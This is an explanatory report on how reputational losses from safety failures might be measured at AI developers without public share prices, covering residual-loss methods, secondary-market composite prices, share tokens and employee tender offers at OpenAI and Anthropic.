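# Gauging reputational loss at AI companies without public share prices

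## What a reputational loss is and why it is hard to see at an unlisted company

A reputational loss is the fall in a company's value after bad news, beyond the direct costs of the event such as fines, repairs and cancelled contracts. It arises because customers, suppliers, lenders and investors who learn that a company broke its word then deal with it on worse terms or take their business elsewhere. Economists have long estimated such losses from the share prices of listed companies. Many of the safety promises made by developers of advanced AI are voluntary, so breaking one may bring no fine, and a loss of value may be the main penalty. Yet OpenAI has no public share price, and Anthropic had none until 19 November 2026. Estimating what a safety failure cost such a company therefore requires a proxy, an observable number used in place of the missing share price.

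### The residual calculation

Nobody observes reputation directly, so researchers subtract everything they can account for and call the remainder reputational. Suppose a listed company is worth $100 billion on Monday. On Tuesday a newspaper shows that it skipped safety tests it had promised to run, and by the evening the company is worth $90 billion. Investors expect it to pay $1 billion in fines, $1 billion in legal costs and $0.5 billion for repairs, and to lose $1.5 billion of profit on contracts that customers cancel at once. The direct costs come to $4 billion, which leaves a reputational loss of $6 billion. (If the whole stock market fell by 1% that day, $1 billion of the drop had nothing to do with the news and the loss is $5 billion.)

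A small error in the valuation causes a large error in the remainder, which is the reputational loss. If an observer knows Tuesday's value only to within 5%, that value could be anywhere from $85.5 billion to $94.5 billion, and the reputational loss could be anywhere from $1.5 billion to $10.5 billion.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, applied this method to US companies that regulators had charged with misreporting their finances. They needed one more term. Investors had overpaid for these companies because the accounts were false, so part of the fall simply corrected the mistake. Their equation is:

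Total fall = fines + class-action settlements + readjustment to accurate accounts + reputation loss

Across the 384 companies with full data, the total fall in value was $152.5 billion. Fines explained 3.3% of it, class actions 5.5% and the readjustment 24.5%, which left 66.6% for reputation. The cases lasted more than four years on average, so investors had to guess the penalties when the news broke. Karpoff and colleagues used the sums that the companies eventually paid, assuming that investors' guesses were right on average. Unlike the definition above, theirs counted all lost sales as reputational loss, along with higher financing costs and the cost of new controls. Treating cancelled contracts as a direct cost gives a smaller reputational loss from the same fall in value.

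The readjustment term has an equivalent in AI. News of a safety lapse may also show that a product works less well than its maker said, in which case part of the fall corrects an inflated price and would have happened eventually.

Reputational losses were easier to isolate in Britain until about 2011, because regulators kept investigations secret until they announced the offence and the penalty together, and private lawsuits rarely followed. Researchers could therefore compare a single share price movement with a known penalty. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, found reputational losses nearly nine times the size of the fines, though they note that a study of a broader sample of corporate lawsuits found smaller losses. The losses appeared only when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, and share prices did not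 react when it had hurt third parties, such as the victims of money laundering.

That second result weakens the hope that investors will police AI safety. Many of the failures that worry safety researchers would harm outsiders who never bought anything from the developer. If the British pattern holds, even a share price that reflected the company's value perfectly might barely move after such a failure, unless customers became alarmed or regulators stepped in. If a proxy stays flat after safety news, it may therefore be too crude to register the loss, or there may have been no loss.

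### What a public share price supplies

The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986, and the news reached the financial wires eight minutes later. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, traced the share prices of the shuttle's four main contractors that day. By noon Lockheed had fallen by about 5% and Rockwell by about 6%. Sell orders for Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, were so one-sided that the New York Stock Exchange had halted trading in it at 11:52. When trading resumed at 12:36, its shares were down 6%. By the close the other three had recovered to losses of 2% to 3%, while Morton Thiokol had lost 11.86%, or about $200 million. Investors had singled out the company more than four months before a presidential commission concluded that the seals in its boosters had failed.

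Maloney and Mulherin then added up what the accident cost the firm: $7 million in settlements with the astronauts' families, $10 million forfeited to NASA, about $40 million in lost profit on repair work, and about $150 million in lost profit on a new NASA contract for which it stopped bidding. The total is close to the $200 million that shareholders lost on the first day. The size of the reputational loss depends on how the last item is classified. Morton Thiokol had never signed that contract, so the lost profit counts as future business lost through damaged standing. Subtracting the other three items from the shareholders' loss leaves a reputational loss of roughly $143 million. An analyst who counted the last item as a cancelled contract would subtract it too and find no reputational loss.

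Four conditions let traders do this in an afternoon, and an unlisted company meets none of them fully. The first is continuous trading. *OpenAI stock*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for unlisted shares, gives 45 to 60 days as the typical time to complete a sale once the parties agree terms, and the company may have a say in whether the sale goes ahead. The second is disclosure. A listed company must publish accounts and report major events, but outsiders cannot establish even OpenAI's revenue. A news summary on the same page puts it at about $50 billion a year on an annualised basis, some $20 billion below earlier figures. The third is short selling, in which a pessimist borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. This allows people who own no shares to push an inflated price down, whereas a pessimist who holds no ordinary unlisted shares can do little except stay away.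 The fourth is having one main class of traded share, as listed companies usually do, because multiplying its price by the number of shares then gives a fair idea of what the company is worth.

A public share price also reflects things other than a company's reputation. Anthropic's shares fell by 6% before the market opened on their second day of trading, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, reported a drop of more than 10% amid a wider sell-off of AI stocks. Anyone looking for a reaction to Anthropic's conduct in that morning's price would first have had to remove the effect of the sell-off.

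### From a share price to a company's value

Employees of an unlisted company usually hold common shares. Investors buy preferred shares, which carry extra rights, such as getting their money back before common holders if the company is sold or wound up. The two have different prices, but the usual headline figure, the post-money valuation, ignores this. It is the price per share in the latest funding round multiplied by the total number of shares, including those just issued. This "fully diluted" count includes stock options and treats each preferred share as the common shares it could convert into.

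*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2018) uses the example of the payments company Square, which had 253 million common shares and options and 135 million preferred shares. Multiplying all 388 million by the latest price of $15.46 gives $6 billion, but this assumes that employees' shares are worth as much as the newest investor's. The published version of the study (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) valued 135 US companies with reported valuations above $1 billion and found that the reported figures were on average 48% above fair value.

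An inflated valuation distorts the measurement of a loss mainly when the overstatement changes after bad news. If it stayed at 48%, percentage changes would still be correct, but it probably grows. The protections on preferred shares are worth most when a company is in trouble, so their price should fall by less than the price of common shares, and a valuation based on the preferred price will understate the loss.

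In OpenAI's March 2026 round, investors paid $687.69 for each preferred share at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. Dividing the valuation by the share price gives about 1.24 billion shares. The table shows the same calculation for other prices that Forge lists. The last row is Forge's own daily estimate.

| Date | Price per share | Stated value of OpenAI | Implied number of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
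| October 2024 | $187.86 | $157 billion | 0.84 billion |
| March 2025 | $306.86 | $300 billion | 0.98 billion |
| December 2025 | $47.14 | $500 billion | 10.6 billion |
| March 2026 | $687.69 | $852 billion | 1.24 billion |
| 13 October 2026 | $954.70 | $1.18 trillion | 1.24 billion |

The December 2025 row does not fit the others, possibly because of a share split, a special class of share or a data error. The price column alone shows a fall of 85% between March and December 2025, while OpenAI's stated value rose by two thirds. Multiplying the March 2026 price by the December 2025 share count would value the company at $7.3 trillion.

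Smaller errors in the share count are harder to spot. An error of 1%, about 12 million shares, changes the March valuation by $8.5 billion. That is almost four times the $2.28 billion that regulators first levied on the telecoms company WorldCom, the largest fine in the sample that Karpoff and colleagues studied. A wrong count has little effect on percentage changes if the observer uses the same count before and after the news, but percentage changes in valuation can mislead when the count itself changes. From March 2025 to March 2026 OpenAI's share price rose by 124% but its valuation by 184%, because the implied number of shares grew by more than a quarter. A holder's gain or loss depends on the share price, so comparing prices for the same class of share is safer.

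Newspapers also mix valuations from before and after the new money. In September 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) gave OpenAI's most recent valuation as $730 billion. That figure comes from the same March round as the $852 billion valuation, but excludes the $122 billion that investors had just put in. A reader who compares the two figures without noticing this could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had lost 14% of its value.

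### Which AI developers are still unlisted

As of December 2026, OpenAI is the only leading American developer without a public share price. Google, Meta and Microsoft have been publicly traded for years. SpaceX, which contains Elon Musk's AI company xAI, listed on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic listed on 19 November. Some smaller developers also remain private, including Reflection AI, which was valued at $27.5 billion in its last round, according to Forge. This report still covers Anthropic because, as with OpenAI, observers had to rely on proxies for most of 2026.

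In June OpenAI took the first formal step towards a listing by confidentially filing a draft prospectus with the US securities regulator, though it stressed that it had not decided to go public (Richmond, 2026, *Sam Altman's OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO, Eyes $850+ Billion Valuation*). Because the filing is confidential, it keeps the company's finances out of public view. In September chief executive Sam Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. In early November the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

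The latest news is less favorable for OpenAI. Citing the *Financial Times*, Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* that the listing was expected in the first half of 2027 and that OpenAI was struggling to close a private funding round. It had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion and was now seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It had made those cuts by the end of October, when Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, linked the smaller commitments to falling AI stocks.

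Reports differ on why the listing slipped. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) presented the September decision as putting safety first. By December, Kitson was attributing the delay to investors' doubts and pressure from Anthropic's flotation. Both accounts may be partly true, and an outsider cannot tell from the delay alone how much each reason mattered.

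### The proxies and the three tests

Observers of unlisted AI companies use six kinds of proxy:

- In the secondary market holders sell existing shares to new buyers, and data firms combine these trades with funding rounds and indications of interest (non-binding statements that someone would buy or sell at a given price) into a composite price, a single daily figure.
- In a tender offer the company organises a sale in which employees and other holders may sell shares at one fixed price.
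- Mutual funds publish a fund mark, the value they assign to an unlisted holding in their own accounts, and the share price of a large listed holder such as Microsoft, which Richmond credits with 27% of OpenAI, may carry some information as well.
- Funding rounds produce a price and a set of terms on which investors put new money into the company.
- On prediction markets people bet on events such as a listing, to which traders on the site Polymarket gave a 68.5% chance for OpenAI by the end of 2026 when Richmond wrote in June.
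- Perpetual futures, available on unlisted companies since late 2025, are cash-settled contracts without an expiry date, which regular payments between buyers and sellers hold near a reference price.

One of the three tests that apply to every proxy is noise, which is how much the proxy moves without news. The company in the worked example lost 10% of its value, and a loss of that size could not be distinguished from normal movement in a measure that often moves by 10% in a quiet week.

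Lag is how long a proxy takes to reflect news. Forge's composite price for OpenAI was the same in mid-July and mid-September 2026, at about $722. By 13 October it was 32% higher, after newspapers had reported talks of a funding round at a $1.2 trillion valuation. It is at least as likely that the price was stale over the summer as that OpenAI's value did not change.

Manipulability is how cheaply an interested party can move the proxy. On the day of the Challenger crash, traders exchanged about $60 million worth of Morton Thiokol shares, between 3% and 4% of the company, and anyone trying to prop up the price would have had to counter all of that trading. On 13 October, Forge counted five active bids for OpenAI shares, totaling $2.31 million. The same page listed OpenAI's valuation as $1.18 trillion.

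## Quotes and trades in second-hand shares

The five bidders for OpenAI shares on Forge had each posted an indication of interest, which did not commit them to buying anything. Turning an indication into a completed sale takes weeks of negotiation and paperwork. Composite prices mix quotes with sales, so their value as evidence of a reputational loss depends on how both come about.

### From a quote to a completed sale

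An employee who wants to sell OpenAI shares on Forge first proves who she is and what she owns, then lists a price, a quantity and a class of share. Her quote expires after 30 days. She usually asks for more than she would accept, and buyers bid less than they would pay, so quotes show only where the bargaining starts. Quotes also adjust slowly to bad news, because a seller loses nothing by leaving her old asking price in place.

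The marketplace records a match when a buyer and a seller agree on terms. The matched price is more informative than any quote because two parties with opposite interests accepted it on a known day.

Most startups require board approval for transfers of common shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026), and many add a right of first refusal, which lets the company or its existing investors buy the shares at the price an outside buyer has agreed to pay. Restrictions on preferred shares vary more, but become much more common once a company is worth over $10 billion. The waiting period can last 90 days or longer. *Q2 2026 US VC Secondary Market Watch* (Zheng and Wilkins, 2026) cites Forge data in which companies whose shares traded used their right of first refusal at an average rate of 17.7% between 2019 and early 2026.

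A company's power to buy the shares itself or block a sale probably pushes recorded prices up. The company has most reason to buy when the price is low, so an outside buyer may have to bid more to get the shares. If the company blocks the sale, the agreed price never enters the record of completed trades.

Settlement adds the longest delay, usually 45 to 60 days on Forge. Suppose a buyer and seller agree on $100 a share on 1 June, and news on 10 June cuts the share's value to $90. If their sale closes on 20 July, the latest completed trade will show $100 almost six weeks after the news. If the buyer backs out, no trade will be recorded. A sale agreed after the news would normally close no earlier than 25 July.

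### Funds that hold shares for several buyers

Many buyers avoid the approval step by investing through a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a fund that holds shares in one company for several investors. The company's shareholder register lists the SPV rather than its investors, so the investors can sell their stakes to each other without asking the company. Zheng and Wilkins report that in the first half of 2026, SPVs that hold shares directly overtook ordinary share sales by value on Caplight, a trading platform and data firm. Some SPVs instead buy stakes in other SPVs, and each layer may charge its own fees.

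Those fees make prices hard to compare. Zheng (2026), in *2025 Annual US VC Secondary Market Watch*, reports that the typical SPV for second-hand shares on Sydecar, a firm that administers SPVs, raised $930,000 from nine investors and charged a 2% management fee and 10% of any profit. In *OpenAI*, the broker Gracia Group offered $300,000 in shares through two layers of SPV, with the same management fee but 30% of any profit.

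Suppose a buyer expects a $100 share to be worth $150 in two years, and the 2% fee applies each year. To earn the same 50% return through an SPV that takes 10% of the profit, he could pay only about $94. If the SPV took 30%, he could pay about $85. Three buyers with the same opinion of the company would therefore offer three different prices. When shares are scarce, sellers add markups, which can distort prices upward instead. *When Access to VC Becomes a Liability* (Stanford, Zheng and Wilkins, 2026) describes a $65 million fraud in which hidden markups sometimes exceeded 95% of the investment's value.

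The buyer also can't be sure that he owns anything. Linqto, a platform that went bankrupt in July 2025, had created more than 500 SPVs, and Stanford and colleagues say it remains unclear whether Linqto ever formally put shares into them. A buyer who sees a 10% chance that his claim is worthless should pay $90 for a $100 share. If a legal warning raises that chance to 30%, he should pay $70. The price then falls by 22% even though the company's value hasn't changed.

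### How data firms build a composite price

Hiive, another marketplace, calculates a weighted average of matches, bids and listings (sellers' quotes), giving matches the most weight and listings the least. Hiive's *OpenAI Stock* (2026) sets out three exclusions:

- bids and listings that deviate significantly from the latest weighted average
- all bids on a listing that the seller withdrew less than an hour after creating it
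- standing bids and listings less than 12 hours old

These rules keep out typing errors and pranks, but they also slow the response to real news. If a scandal cut a company's value by 30% overnight, genuine new bids would look like outliers, and Hiive might discard them until matches had lowered the average. Some matches never become completed sales, although Hiive removes transactions that the parties cancel early. Hiive also relies on users to state which class of share they are trading, so the average may mix common and preferred shares.

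Forge uses a wider range of inputs. Its composite price combines second-hand trades on its own and other platforms, funding-round prices from companies' legal filings, and indications of interest on its site. According to Forge, a proprietary model ranks these by type and age, so an outsider cannot tell how much of today's price comes from a sale negotiated months ago. Forge warns that the price may rest on very few inputs and may not be one at which anyone could trade.

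Caplight estimates share prices from funding rounds, closed trades, bids and offers, and the prices of similar listed companies. Morningstar (2026), which buys Caplight's data, puts the average transaction at $2.5 million. Caplight adjusts closed prices for SPV fees, which removes one of the distortions described above, and then fits a smooth curve through the scattered points. Smoothing tends to turn a one-day drop from $100 to $90 into a gradual decline. If Caplight refits the curve as later trades arrive, the decline can appear to begin before the news that caused it.

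Morningstar blends Caplight's prices with those of Zanbato, a trading venue for institutions, using a statistical technique called a Kalman filter. In simplified form:

New estimate = old estimate + *K* × (new price − old estimate)

*K* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when Morningstar trusts the new price more. If *K* were 0.3 and both suppliers cut their price from $100 to $90, the estimate would be $97 after one day and still about $91.70 after five. Morningstar trusts the supplier whose prices have been steadier, so a supplier that picks up a real shock first may lose influence. Morningstar fills missing days by drawing a straight line between the known prices on either side, so if the price was $100 on Monday and $90 on Friday, it records $95 for Wednesday, even if nobody quoted that price.

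An older Morningstar method, built on data from its subsidiary PitchBook, leaves out second-hand trades altogether. Morningstar (2023) starts with the company's latest funding round and reduces its influence by a factor of e^(−*t*/252), where *t* is the number of trading days since the round and 252 is the number in a year:

| Trading days since the round | Calculation | Influence remaining |
|---|---|---|
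| 30 | e^(−0.119) | 89% |
| 126 | e^(−0.5) | 61% |
| 252 | e^(−1) | 37% |

The round loses half its influence after about 175 trading days, or a little over eight months. As that influence fades, Morningstar relies more on recent funding rounds at similar unlisted companies and on an index of listed companies in the same line of business. It chose the weights by fitting the model to more than 9,000 past deals.

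A safety scandal at OpenAI could not directly affect this estimate until OpenAI next raised money. The estimate might fall sooner if the scandal frightened AI investors generally, but that fall would reflect a loss across the sector. Morningstar advises caution in using the method to value individual companies because it designed the method for indexes.

Nasdaq Private Market, whose data some prediction markets use to settle bets, covers a different part of the trade. It runs tender offers for companies, worth $13.2 billion in 2025 by Zheng's count, so its records include large sales at a single fixed price.

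### How little trading lies behind the prices

Zheng estimated that investors and employees sold between $62.5 billion and $120.9 billion of existing shares in US startups in 2025. Only $24.8 billion of this comes from known transactions, after a rough correction for double counting. Zheng modelled the rest by assuming, for example, that holders would sell 30% of stakes from funding rounds more than ten years old, but only 1% of those from recent rounds. The lower estimate excludes SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic from the modelled part, which accounts for the entire difference between the two estimates.

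Tender offers make up $18.4 billion of the known total. That leaves about $6.4 billion of trades through marketplaces and brokers, or about $25 million per trading day for all US startups combined. Investors traded more than twice that daily amount in Morton Thiokol stock alone on the day of the Challenger accident.

Trading has grown since. For the year to June 2026, Zheng and Wilkins put the range at $90.3 billion to $123.9 billion, with $29.7 billion in known transactions. Trading remains concentrated in a few companies. The 20 most traded companies accounted for 86.4% of the value traded on Hiive in the last quarter of 2025, and the top five for 55.6%. In the second quarter of 2026, the figures were 86% and 50.3%.

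Concentrated trading should make composite prices for OpenAI and Anthropic more reliable than those for obscure startups, but they are still based on little data. Forge rated market activity in OpenAI as "high", but the five OpenAI bids there averaged $462,000 and would together have bought about 2,400 shares at Forge's price.

When a market consists of a few large trades, one seller in a hurry can also move the price. Garfinkle (2026), in *To get into Anthropic right now, you need at least $25 million*, reports that buyers of Anthropic shares needed at least that much to have much chance of a deal in September 2026, while $500,000 to $1 million was enough for OpenAI.

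### The slump in demand for OpenAI shares in spring 2026

On 1 April 2026, the day after OpenAI announced that it had completed its March funding round, Parmar (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Falling Out of Favor With Secondary Buyers* that about six hedge funds, venture capital firms and other institutions were trying to sell some $600 million of OpenAI shares through a marketplace called Next Round Capital. Its founder, Ken Smythe, said he could not find a buyer among hundreds of institutional investors. A year earlier the shares would have sold within days. Buyers had also told him they had $2 billion ready to spend on Anthropic.

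The unsold stake was only about 0.07% of OpenAI, yet Next Round's bids valued the company at about $765 billion, just 10% less than the funding round. A stake can go unsold despite such bids if the bids are small or the seller refuses the discount. The table compares the prices available that spring, using the share count from the March round to convert between price and valuation. Caplight's April figure is calculated from its July valuation of $933 billion, which Business Insider's *OpenAI has seen a 'resurgence' of interest in secondary markets* described as 20% higher than three months earlier.

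| Measure | Date in 2026 | Price per share | Value of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding round | 31 March | $688 | $852 billion |
| Bids at Next Round | About 1 April | $617 | $765 billion |
| Forge composite | Mid-April | $715 | $886 billion |
| Caplight | April | $628 | $778 billion |
| Hiive composite | Late April | $608 | $753 billion |

Two weeks after Parmar's story, Forge's price was 4% above the funding-round price. Forge uses funding rounds as an input, so the round that had just closed probably held its composite price up. From mid-April to mid-July, Forge's price rose by less than 1%, while Caplight's valuation rose by 20% over roughly the same period. The gap between Forge and Hiive could also be mistaken for a reputational loss. Someone who used Forge's April price as "before" and Hiive's April price as "after" would find a 15% fall, but most or all of it might come from the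 change of supplier.

People in the market gave several reasons for the slump. Adam Crawley, co-founder of the marketplace Augment, told Parmar that Anthropic offered a better balance of risk and reward, because its last valuation was only $380 billion and buyers were betting it would catch up with OpenAI's. He also thought Anthropic was growing faster because of its lead among business customers. Some investors worried about OpenAI's operating costs and infrastructure spending commitments. Dave McClure, who runs a fund that buys second-hand shares, later blamed a run of bad news in the first quarter, including slower growth, executives falling ill or leaving, and Elon Musk's lawsuit.

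Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's own share sale drew buyers away from the second-hand market, even if investors thought no less of the company. OpenAI had just sold around $3 billion of shares to individuals through three large banks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026). Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were offering OpenAI shares without taking a cut of the profit, whereas Goldman charged its usual cut, often 15% to 20%, on Anthropic. Wealthy clients had little reason to pay a broker for something their bank sold more cheaply. The round may also have added sellers, since Parmar notes that existing investors sometimes join a round to avoid offending the founders, then sell part of their exposure second-hand.

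These accounts are compatible, and the later recovery supports more than one of them. By July OpenAI had released new models and its coding product was growing, which fits the view that buyers had doubted the business. OpenAI had also become cheaper than Anthropic, which fits Crawley's argument about relative prices. Neither Crawley nor McClure mentioned OpenAI's safety record. Anthropic was attracting record demand in the same week that it accidentally released internal source code, its second security lapse within days.

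### Who can move the price

Indications of interest are the easiest input to distort because they are free to post. Hiive's exclusions would filter out an absurd bid or one posted that morning. They are less effective against a patient shareholder who keeps several bids slightly above the average, waits for the average to rise, and then raises them again. His main risk is that someone accepts a bid, which forces him to buy or back out openly.

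Much of what journalists report about demand comes from the people who run marketplaces and brokerages, which earn money when shares change hands. Smythe's story is more credible because a broker gains little by announcing that he cannot sell his clients' shares. But he was also advertising $2 billion of demand to Anthropic shareholders who might be thinking of selling.

The company has the most power over trades in its shares. It can refuse transfers, buy the shares through its right of first refusal, or admit so few buyers that the price rises. Clara Vydyanath of the investment firm Underline Capital told Garfinkle that Anthropic had "really tightened" its process for letting people in, and a broker put demand at three to five times supply. Caplight valued Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion at the time. Some of that value may have reflected scarcity Anthropic had helped create. After a scandal,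 a company could also block the cut-price sales that would reveal the damage.

### The void-transfer statements and the fall in tokens

A company can also push down the price of informal claims on its shares by reminding buyers that it may not honour them. This happened in May 2026, although the rules were older. In a notice dated 16 July 2025, OpenAI (2025) had declared that any direct or indirect transfer without its written consent was void. It warned about SPVs, "forward" contracts (in which a holder promises to deliver shares later) and tokens (digital certificates traded on a blockchain). Stanford and colleagues link OpenAI's stance to the trading app Robinhood, which had launched tokens in Europe backed by its stake in an SPV.

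Anthropic (2026) published a similar notice on 11 February. It covers common and preferred shares, declares any transfer without board approval void, and bars SPVs from acquiring stock. Anthropic advises anyone offered even an indirect investment to "assume that it is invalid".

The notice drew wide attention only in the second week of May, after Anthropic updated it. Quartz (2026) listed the eight firms that Anthropic named as unauthorised: Open Door Partners, Unicorns Exchange, Pachamama, Lionheart Ventures, Hiive, Forge, Sydecar and Upmarket. Hiive and Forge, whose composite prices observers use to value Anthropic's rivals, told Axios that they handle only transfers the company has approved. Forge asked Anthropic to remove its name from the list.

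The steepest recorded falls were in PreStocks tokens, which track the implied value of unlisted companies. The PreStocks platform uses SPVs, according to CoinMarketCap's *Anthropic and OpenAI Warn Pre-IPO Token Structures Are Invalid*, so the warnings concerned the basis of its product. The Block's *Anthropic, OpenAI tokenized PreStocks on Solana plunge after unauthorized equity transfer warnings* (2026) reported that the Anthropic token fell by about 38%, to $879, and the OpenAI token by about 46%, to $1,080, between late on Tuesday 12 May and early the next morning. CoinMarketCap reported seven-day falls of 34% and 39%.

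A 46% fall in OpenAI's $852 billion valuation would be a loss of $392 billion, but nothing in the news supports such a figure. The warnings concerned who could own the shares, and OpenAI's published notice was ten months old. Buyers had become less confident that a token entitled them to anything, as in the earlier example of a claim that might prove worthless.

The tokens had also been very expensive. The OpenAI token had traded at about $2,000 before the fall. If each token stood for one share, that was nearly three times the March funding price, and the token was still 57% above that price afterwards. The website Beluga calculated that Anthropic's token had implied a valuation above $1.5 trillion on 11 May, while the platform reportedly held about $23 million in assets. After the fall, all the Anthropic tokens together were worth $8.3 million and the OpenAI tokens $2.2 million, and in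 a market this small, very little money can move prices a long way.

The legal threat was probably weaker than it sounded. Under Delaware law, a company needs shareholders' consent to restrict transfers of shares they already hold. Axios expected little enforcement because a legal fight could have delayed Anthropic's listing. Zheng and Wilkins also thought Anthropic was unlikely to cancel shares that SPVs already held. By mid-July, Anthropic had removed seven of the eight firms from its list, leaving only Unicorns Exchange, though it stressed that removing a firm did not mean approving its investments.

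In mid-June the token was at about $697, still a fifth below its price on the morning of 13 May, according to Miller (2026) in *Understanding the Decline of the PreStocks Token Linked to Anthropic*. But by the end of June Anthropic had raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, about two and a half times that of its previous round.

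## Prices in employee share sales

In a tender offer the company approves every transfer in advance, so buyers don't have the doubts about ownership that sank the PreStocks tokens. Tender offers also involve far more money than those tokens did. OpenAI's current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 and about $7 billion in August 2026. But the company has the final say over the price and usually copies it from its latest funding round. The quantity sold is more informative than the price, though harder to interpret.

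### How a tender offer works

The company first decides who may sell. Listed companies must open a tender offer to every holder of the shares at the same price, but unlisted companies can choose who takes part, according to *Tender Offers*, a guide from Gunderson Dettmer, a law firm that has worked on more than 250 of these deals. Many allow only employees who have worked there for at least two years. Companies also limit how much each person can sell, so that staff still have a reason to stay. In the firm's *Private Market Liquidity*, a review of nearly 250 deals, the median limit for current staff was 20% of the shares they had fully earned.

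Outside investors are the usual buyers, although companies increasingly buy the shares themselves. US rules have long required an offer to stay open for at least 20 business days. In April 2026 the SEC (2026), the US securities regulator, cut the minimum to 10 for unlisted companies that buy their own shares for cash at a fixed price. A company using the shorter window must announce any price change at least five business days before the offer closes. If a scandal broke with three days left, the company would have to extend the offer before it could lower the price.

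Companies often price an employee share sale by copying the price from their last funding round. This saves a negotiation, and the company can defend the figure to its staff because investors recently paid it. Gunderson Dettmer found that 60% of recent tender offers matched the last round exactly. Discounts of 5% to 20% are also frequent when employees sell common shares, since those shares lack the protections of preferred ones. Carta's *Tender-offer activity reaches a four-year high*, which covers offers that the share-registry firm administered in the first half of 2026, found that the median discount to the last round's price was zero even when that round was at least a year old.

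Suppose investors pay $100 a share in March, a scandal in June cuts the value to $80, and the company holds a tender offer in August. If the company buys the shares itself at the March price, the recorded price will be $100. If outside investors were the buyers, they would refuse to pay that much, so the company would have to lower the price, shrink the sale or cancel it.

OpenAI has copied the price of its last round in two of its four most recent sales:

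| Sale | Buyers | Amount sold | Value of OpenAI at the sale price | Value at the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Investors led by Thrive Capital | Up to $1 billion or more planned | $86 billion | About $28 billion |
| Late 2024 | SoftBank | $1.5 billion | $157 billion | $157 billion |
| October 2025 | Thrive, SoftBank and others | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | $300 billion |
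| August 2026 | OpenAI | About $7 billion | $852 billion | $852 billion |

The sales at valuations of $86 billion and $500 billion provided new information because outsiders agreed to pay far more than the last round's price. The late 2024 sale provided almost none, since Fortune (2024) matched its price of $210 a share to the $157 billion valuation from that October's round. Forge lists a price of $187.86 a share for that round. The 12% gap probably comes from different ways of counting shares, since the valuation was the same.

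### The appraisal behind employee stock options

The price in a tender offer is easy to confuse with a 409A valuation, which is an independent appraisal of a company's common shares, named after a section of the US tax code. Companies pay for these appraisals because they grant employees stock options, which let them buy shares later at a price fixed on the day of the grant. If that price is below the shares' fair value that day, US tax law penalises both the company and the employee. A company can generally rely on an appraisal for up to 12 months, but needs a new one sooner if something important happens, such as a funding round.

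Companies want a low appraisal because it lets new recruits buy shares cheaply. According to Gunderson Dettmer, tender prices are virtually always higher than the appraised value. Carta's *A founder's guide to the tender offer* gives a hypothetical example in which investors last paid $50 for a preferred share, the appraiser values a common share at $15, and a buyer offers employees $40.

Appraisals are a weak signal of reputational loss because companies rarely publish them and they can change for technical reasons. A company that has just paid employees $10 a share will struggle to justify a $2 appraisal, so the next figure may jump even if the business hasn't improved. After bad news, a company also has a reason to order a new appraisal quickly, since a lower figure makes its options more attractive to recruits. The size and timing of a fall in the appraisal would therefore depend partly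 on the company's hiring plans.

### What the quantity sold can reveal

Carta tracks two measures of quantity, which Dowd and Shad (2024), in *Startups are renewing their embrace of tender offers in 2024*, define as follows:

- Subscription rate = shares that holders offer to sell ÷ shares that buyers want
- Participation rate = people who sell ÷ people invited to sell

In the second quarter of 2026, the median subscription rate was 93.1% and the median participation rate was 57.9%. The subscription rate changes with the market. Carta's *Tender offers are helping fill the gap* put the median at 73.8% in early 2021 and 99.9% in the first half of 2025.

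Employees often know things that investors do not, including whether their employer is keeping its safety promises. If they rushed to sell, that could be an early warning. If few sold, they might expect the price to rise, and Anthropic's sale in early 2026 fits that explanation well. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in February that the company would use the same valuation as the funding round it was then negotiating. (The round's later headline figure of $380 billion includes the new money.)

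Investors reportedly wanted to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of Anthropic's shares, but employees sold less than that. Some may have held back because they expected a better price after a listing, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. Smalera (2026), writing for the marketplace Augment, reports that within days of the sale closing Anthropic disclosed annualised revenue of more than $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Investors were soon offering to invest at a valuation of $800 billion, and Forge's price implied more than $1 trillion. Augment earns money from second-hand trades and has an interest in making tender prices look too low, but the employees who waited were right.

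### OpenAI's sale to outside investors in October 2025

OpenAI's employees also sold less than they could have. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) described the planned sale in mid-August. OpenAI later raised the ceiling to $10.3 billion, but employees sold only about two thirds of that amount, according to *OpenAI completes $6.6B share sale at $500B valuation* (Yeni Şafak, 2025). A person familiar with the deal said the shortfall could mean staff were confident in the company's long-term prospects (Ghaffary, 2025, *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX*).

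That explanation suits OpenAI, but the figures don't establish it. The 64% take-up is the amount sold divided by the amount OpenAI allowed, whereas Carta's subscription rate uses the amount buyers wanted as the denominator. If the investors had agreed to buy only $7 billion, that limit would explain most of the gap between the amount allowed and the amount sold. Measured against the original $6 billion target, take-up was 110%.

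Because OpenAI limited individual sales, the total may also understate how much employees wanted to sell. The Cryptonomist's *$6.6B OpenAI secondary share sale values the company at $852B* (2026) reports that more than 600 people took part and that 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million. Those 75 sold $2.25 billion in shares, about a third of the total. The others sold an average of about $8 million each.

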